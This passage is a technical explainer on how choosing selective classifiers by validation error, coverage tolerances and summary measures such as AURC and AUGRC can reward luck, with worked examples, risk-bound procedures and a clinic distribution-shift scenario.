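Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a lead of 0.19 points over softmax response at this coverage, or about 8 fewer mistakes in 4,000 answers. Their comparison is more reliable than the developer's because it used 10,000 test images and three training runs. If the developer scored the two methods on separate sets of 5,000 images, the difference would have a standard error of 0.22 points, which is larger than the lead. Each method would need about 21,000 answers for the lead to be twice its standard error.

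Scoring both methods on the same images helps, because the mistakes they share cancel out. If they have 20 mistakes in common, the comparison is between the 14 mistakes made only by one method and the 22 made only by the other. The difference of 8 has a standard error of 6, so it is still weak evidence.

Abstention makes this problem worse. At full coverage, an ordinary network with an error of 6.79% makes about 340 mistakes on 5,000 images, and the standard error is 5% of the error rate. For SelectiveNet, the standard error is 17% of the error rate at a coverage of 0.80 and about 30% at 0.70, where only 11 mistakes remain. Many of the improvements in this literature reduce selective error by 10% to 25%, so a validation set of this size can't reliably detect them.

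The problem is much worse with small datasets. BreastMNIST, the smallest in the benchmark, has about 78 validation images, so a network with a coverage of 0.7 answers about 55 of them. If 20 equally good settings all had a true error of 10%, each would make five or six mistakes on average, but the one with the fewest would typically make about two. Rabanser and Papernot recommend more validation data to reduce this noise, though halving it takes four times as many examples.

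### The best of twenty

Choosing the model with the lowest validation error favors lucky models as well as good ones. To see how much luck can matter, suppose every candidate has a true error of 0.86% and the developer scores each on a different set of 4,000 answers. The table gives the average validation error of the selected model, using a normal approximation.

| Equally good models tried | Apparent error of the best |
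|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86% |
| 5 | 0.69% |
| 20 | 0.59% |
| 50 | 0.53% |

The best of 20 candidates appears to make almost a third fewer mistakes, but its error on new data is still 0.86%. In practice, developers score all candidates on the same images, so their scores rise and fall together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 appears to have an error of 0.67%.

Choosing among candidates is still worthwhile when their true errors differ. Suppose the true errors have a mean of 0.86% and a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, and the developer again scores the candidates independently. The best-scoring of 20 would have an apparent error of about 0.53% and a true error of about 0.75%. It would be better than the average candidate, but by only about a third as much as its score suggests.

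*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a small example from CIFAR-10. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy out of 40 epochs was right on 93.95% of the 2,000 images used to choose it and on 92.92% of the 10,000 test images. Selection probably explains only part of the drop. The final checkpoint, which was not selected, also scored 93.75% on the 2,000 images, so those images may have been a little easy.

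Choosing the best of many random seeds also selects for luck. Barnes and Barnes found their largest gain, 4.5 points, by comparing the best of 50 controlled networks with the best of 50 ordinary ones on 5,000 test examples. At an abstention rate of 90%, each network answers only 500 of those examples. If 80% of the answers are right, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the best of 50 equally good networks could appear 4 points better than average. Much of this luck should cancel because both groups had 50 networks, but a 4-point advantage from luck is almost as large as the reported gain.

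### Evidence from 36,000 networks

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much developers inflate a score when they choose settings on the same data they use to report it. They covered two image or signal benchmarks and three language tasks, with eight network designs for each. In each of 30 runs per design, they drew new data splits and trained 30 networks with random settings. They then compared the test accuracy of the network that did best on validation data with that of the network that did best on test data.

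Choosing models on the test data raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the language tasks, which have much less data. The CIFAR-10 gain did not carry over to 2,000 new images of the same kind.

These gains are smaller than those calculated for equally good, independent models. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so the best of 30 such models would have gained about half a point. Real settings differ in quality, and a good setting tends to do well on both datasets. The figures in the table above are therefore closer to a worst case than a typical one.

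Unequal treatment distorted the rankings more than the inflation itself did. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one network on the test data and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 networks overtook a rival. When they tuned every network on the test data, only two did, and each was nearly tied with the network it passed. Rankings can therefore stay nearly the same despite some misuse of the data if every method gets the same number of tries on the same examples.

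It is unclear how far this reassurance extends to abstention. Fregonara and colleagues studied accuracy at full coverage, where many mistakes remain. An inflation of 0.1 points is about 2% of their CIFAR-10 networks' error, but it would be more than half of SelectiveNet's lead at 0.80 coverage. They also sampled settings at random. A search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting, like the one in the abstention benchmark, could fit the evaluation data more closely.

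### When answering less looks like progress

SelectiveNet's error on CIFAR-10 was 1.43% at a coverage of 0.85, 0.86% at 0.80 and 0.48% at 0.75. With a target of 0.80 and a tolerance of 0.05, all three would qualify, and the one with the lowest coverage would have about a third of the error of the one with the highest. With a tolerance of 0.1, the qualifying errors would range from 0.32% to 2.43%.

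As coverage rises, the last images a network answers are those it classifies with the least confidence. Between coverages of 0.80 and 0.85, SelectiveNet got about 11% of the additional images wrong. Leaving these images out improves average accuracy without improving the network's predictions on the rest.

A worse method can win this way. Softmax response had a higher error than SelectiveNet at each of these coverages, but its 0.63% error at 0.75 coverage is lower than SelectiveNet's 0.86% at 0.80. If the two selection rules compute accuracy only on the answered inputs, they favor candidates near the low end of the permitted coverage.

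The developer can fix this by resetting every candidate's threshold so that all have the same coverage before comparing them. This also makes a tolerance unnecessary.

The same precaution applies to the final test. Around 0.80 coverage, a two-point change in coverage changes the error by about 0.19 points, which is SelectiveNet's whole lead, and a threshold set on a modest calibration set can easily miss the target coverage by two points. Barnes and Barnes compared their controlled networks with ordinary ones at the same coverage, so the slack in their rule did not give the controlled networks an unfair advantage, though it may have affected which epoch they kept.

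### Four summary measures

Developers who don't have a coverage target, or who want one figure for a whole risk-coverage curve, choose by a summary measure. Four are common:

- AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve.
- E-AURC is the excess of that area over a perfect ranking's.
- AUROC is the probability that a random right answer has a higher selection score than a random wrong one.
- AUGRC is like AURC, but at each coverage it divides the mistakes by the number of all inputs instead of the number answered.

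Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed AUGRC. For a classifier with accuracy $a$ at full coverage, they showed that

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

It therefore improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. A lower value is better for every measure except AUROC.

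The four measures can put the same classifiers in four different orders. The table compares three classifiers on ten inputs, ranked from the highest selection score to the lowest.

| Classifier | Ranks of wrong answers | AURC | E-AURC | AUROC | AUGRC | Error at 0.4 | Error at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 10 | .324 | .259 | .67 | .115 | 25% | 14% |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | .197 | .132 | .57 | .135 | 0% | 43% |
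| C | 5 to 10 | .262 | 0 | 1.00 | .180 | 0% | 43% |

B has the best AURC, C has the best E-AURC and AUROC, and A has the best AUGRC. C's ranking is perfect, but it gets six of ten answers wrong, which neither E-AURC nor AUROC penalizes. A is clearly the best model for a coverage target of 0.7 but the worst for a target of 0.4.

AURC is hard on A because of its one confident mistake. A mistake at rank $r$ out of $N$ counts in the selective risk at every coverage from $r/N$ upwards, and at low coverage it is one of very few answers. It adds about

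$$\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{N}{r}$$

to the area. With 10,000 inputs, a mistake at the very top adds as much as 14 mistakes halfway down the ranking. In AUGRC, it adds as much as two.

This affected Traub and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison of a Deep Gamblers network, which used its reserve as the score, with a network that used Monte Carlo dropout. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC, mainly because of a handful of confident mistakes among Deep Gamblers' 446 errors. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the worse AURC may partly reflect errors in the data. In a larger test with 13 selection scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

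*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns against using AUROC to compare different classifiers, and a new training method produces a different classifier whenever it changes the predictions. A network that corrects its easy-to-detect mistakes can end up with a lower AUROC because only hard-to-detect ones remain. None of the four measures accounts for some mistakes being more harmful than others, unless the developer replaces the error rate with a suitable loss. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC and a cost-based measure can rank two systems in opposite orders.

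When the target coverage is fixed, the natural criterion is the selective error at that coverage. Gogulapati's results show that a summary over all thresholds, such as AUROC, can be a poor guide to it. A score based on the entropy of the class probabilities had an AUROC of .923, while a score that also used each image's distance from typical features of its predicted class had .881. At a coverage of 0.7, the entropy score accepted 43 mistakes and the combined score accepted 111. At 0.9, the counts were 281 and 286, so a user with that target had little reason to prefer either. Summaries are less noisy, however, because they use every mistake in the validation set. A developer could use one to discard clearly inferior candidates, then compare the rest at the target coverage.

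### A good network with a broken score

Choosing a network by how well it abstains can also rule out one whose only fault is easy to fix. In *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) studied 84 networks trained on ImageNet. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, was very accurate, but its confidence scores did a poor job of separating its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

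They measured this with a rescaled E-AURC that is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. With softmax response, EfficientNet-V2-XL scored 0.44, while VGG16, an older and less accurate network, scored 0.18. VGG16 was therefore a much better choice by this measure.

Cattelan and Silva left the network unchanged and replaced its selection score. If $z$ is the list of raw outputs, their score is

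$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\|z\|_p}, \qquad \|z\|_p = \Big(\sum_k |z_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The new score measures the largest output relative to the overall size of the outputs. For example, softmax response ranks an input with outputs of 10, 5 and 5 above one with outputs of 4, 0 and 0, scoring them .987 and .965. With $p = 2$, the new score reverses the order, giving the first input .82 and the second 1.

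Choosing $p$ on 5,000 labeled images lowered EfficientNet-V2-XL's score on the other 45,000 from 0.44 to 0.17, slightly better than VGG16's score. Even the margin between its two largest raw outputs, which needs no tuning, gave 0.19. None of the alternatives helped VGG16.

The new score substantially improved 58 of the 84 networks, and with it their ranking by AURC almost matched their ranking by accuracy. A developer choosing among finished networks can therefore start with the most accurate ones and then look for a good selection score. Tuning the score is also a choice made on validation data, but it carries little risk here because $p$ is the only number to set. Fewer than 500 images were enough to find a nearly optimal value.

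### Separate data for each decision

The simplest protection against lucky winners is to keep the validation, calibration and test sets separate, as the benchmark did. Gogulapati went further and divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as follows:

| Purpose | Images |
|---|---|
| Training the network | 45,000 |
| Choosing the checkpoint | 2,000 |
| Computing typical features of each class | 1,000 |
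| Fitting the combined scores and listing candidate thresholds | 1,000 |
| Choosing the threshold | 1,000 |

The official 10,000 test images served only for the final measurement.

Reserving a separate test set makes the reported error unbiased but doesn't improve the choice of model. The developer may still pick a model that did well on the validation data by chance, then learn from the test set that it is ordinary. If they pick another model because of that result, the test set has become validation data. Reserving images for testing also leaves fewer for training, which matters most for small datasets.

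When candidates are very close, combining them in an ensemble can be better than choosing, at the price of more computation for every answer.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

An honest estimate can still be too low by chance. A developer who needs assurance that the error stays under a ceiling can use selection with guaranteed risk, the algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv used in 2017 for their 1% ceiling on CIFAR-10. For a threshold that answers $m$ calibration inputs and gets $k$ wrong, it computes an upper bound $b$ on the true error by solving

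$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta'.$$

The left side is the probability of making $k$ or fewer mistakes if the true error is $b$. If $\delta'$ is small, a true error above $b$ would make the observed result very unlikely. The algorithm searches for the lowest threshold whose bound is under the ceiling.

The more thresholds the algorithm checks, the more likely one is to pass by chance, so it divides the permitted failure probability among the checks. A binary search through 5,000 inputs checks 13 thresholds. If the overall failure probability is 0.001, each check is allowed about 0.00008.

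The bounds published for CIFAR-10 don't seem to follow from this formula. With a 1% error ceiling, the network answered about 3,911 calibration images and made about 31 mistakes, an error of 0.79%. The paper gives a bound of 0.99%, but the formula gives about 1.5%. At that error rate, a bound of 0.99% would require roughly 35,000 answers. The errors of a similar network in the SelectiveNet experiments suggest that a true 1% guarantee would have allowed coverage nearer 70% than the published 79%. The network's error on the test images did stay under 1%.

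The search also chooses each threshold based on earlier results, but the proof assumes the thresholds are fixed. Listing the candidate thresholds in advance avoids this problem. The method is still used. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, and checks the resulting error on separate data.

### Correcting for every try

The guarantee applies to one network. If a developer runs the algorithm on 20 networks, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one guarantee is false could be as high as 64% even if the failures are independent. A developer who then picks the network with the highest coverage may well pick one with a false guarantee, because a network that was lucky on the calibration set is allowed to answer more often.

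Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, handle this by treating every candidate as a hypothesis to test. A candidate can be a threshold, a training setting or a combination of several. The procedure has four steps:

1. List $N$ candidates without looking at the calibration data.
2. For each, assume that its true error is above the ceiling, and compute a p-value, which limits the probability of a calibration result this good under that assumption.
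3. Keep the candidates with a p-value of at most $\delta/N$. This division is the Bonferroni correction.
4. Choose freely among the survivors, for instance the one with the highest coverage.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every remaining candidate meets the ceiling, so the developer can reuse the same calibration data for the last step without weakening the guarantee.

For example, suppose the error ceiling is 1.2% and a network makes 34 mistakes in 4,000 answers. The p-value is about 0.02, so the network passes at $\delta = 0.05$ if the developer tested only this network. If the developer tested 20 networks, the limit is $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ and this one fails. It would have needed 29 or fewer mistakes to pass.

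The correction raises the upper bound on error more when there are more candidates. Gogulapati tested 315 rules together, combining five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set. With the entropy score, the model made 15 mistakes in 846 calibration answers, an error rate of 1.8%. The corrected upper bound was 4.0%, whereas a single test would have given about 2.7%. The table shows the share of test images the model could answer with the entropy score and with the combined score under a 5% error ceiling.

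| Calibration images | Entropy | Entropy, confidence and distance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | No rule passed |
| 500 | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% |

With this many rules, proving an error below 5% takes at least 171 answers, even if all of them are correct. A set of 250 images leaves little room for mistakes, and about three of the 175 answers that the combined score ranks as most reliable are wrong. Gogulapati trained only one network, so the exact coverages would differ in another run.

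Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a less conservative correction for candidates with a natural order. The developer fixes the order in advance, tests each candidate at the full $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. For thresholds, the order could run from strict to lenient. But it can't start with a threshold so strict that the model answers very few inputs, because showing at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes at least 59 answers, even if none are wrong.

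*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes the most lenient threshold that meets the risk ceiling on the calibration data. To limit the error from a lucky calibration sample, it works out how stable that choice is when the data change slightly. Many earlier guarantees of this kind required the risk to move in one direction as the threshold rises, which selective risk doesn't always do.

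### Validation data without the hard cases

All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. If the source differs, even a careful procedure can select a model that abstains for the wrong reasons.

Suppose a clinic tests two classifiers on photographs of skin. In its validation data, 80% of the photographs are sharp and the rest are blurred. Both classifiers err on 1% of the sharp photographs and 12% of the blurred ones. The first classifier bases its selection score on sharpness alone, so at a coverage of 0.8 it answers exactly the sharp photographs and has an error of 1.0%. The second bases its score on whether the skin condition looks familiar. At the same coverage, it answers a few blurred photographs in place of sharp ones and has an error of 1.7%, so the clinic chooses the first.

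Then the clinic buys a new camera, which produces 15% of the photographs. These are sharp but unlike anything in the training data, and both classifiers get 40% of them wrong. Familiar sharp photographs now make up 70% of the total and blurred ones 15%. The clinic resets both thresholds to keep coverage at 0.8.

| Classifier | Error on validation data | Error with the new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by sharpness | 1.0% | 7.9% |
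| Scores by familiarity | 1.7% | 3.6% |

The first classifier answers new photographs as readily as familiar sharp ones. The second abstains on most new photographs, and its 3.6% figure is based on their making up only 2 of every 80 answers. No amount of the original validation data would have revealed this difference, because every sharp photograph in it was also familiar.

A method chosen on validation data can still work when the inputs change. Cattelan and Silva tuned their selection score on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on artificially corrupted ones. They measured the share of photographs that a ResNet-50 network could classify while keeping its original accuracy of 80.9%. At a medium level of corruption, the new score raised this share from 41% to 48%, and it also helped at every other level. But corruption makes familiar objects harder to see, which is a milder change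 than a new kind of input.

When developers add unfamiliar inputs to the validation set, how they score the models also matters. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, and allows two selection scores with separate thresholds instead of one. This can change which method ranks first. Its version of AURC uses the most favorable combination of thresholds, so it measures the best result two scores could achieve, and a developer who sets the thresholds on other data may get worse results.

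The clinic could have avoided its mistake with a small number of photographs from the new camera. Out of 100, the first classifier would answer about 94 and get 38 of those wrong, while the second would answer about 13 and get 5 wrong.
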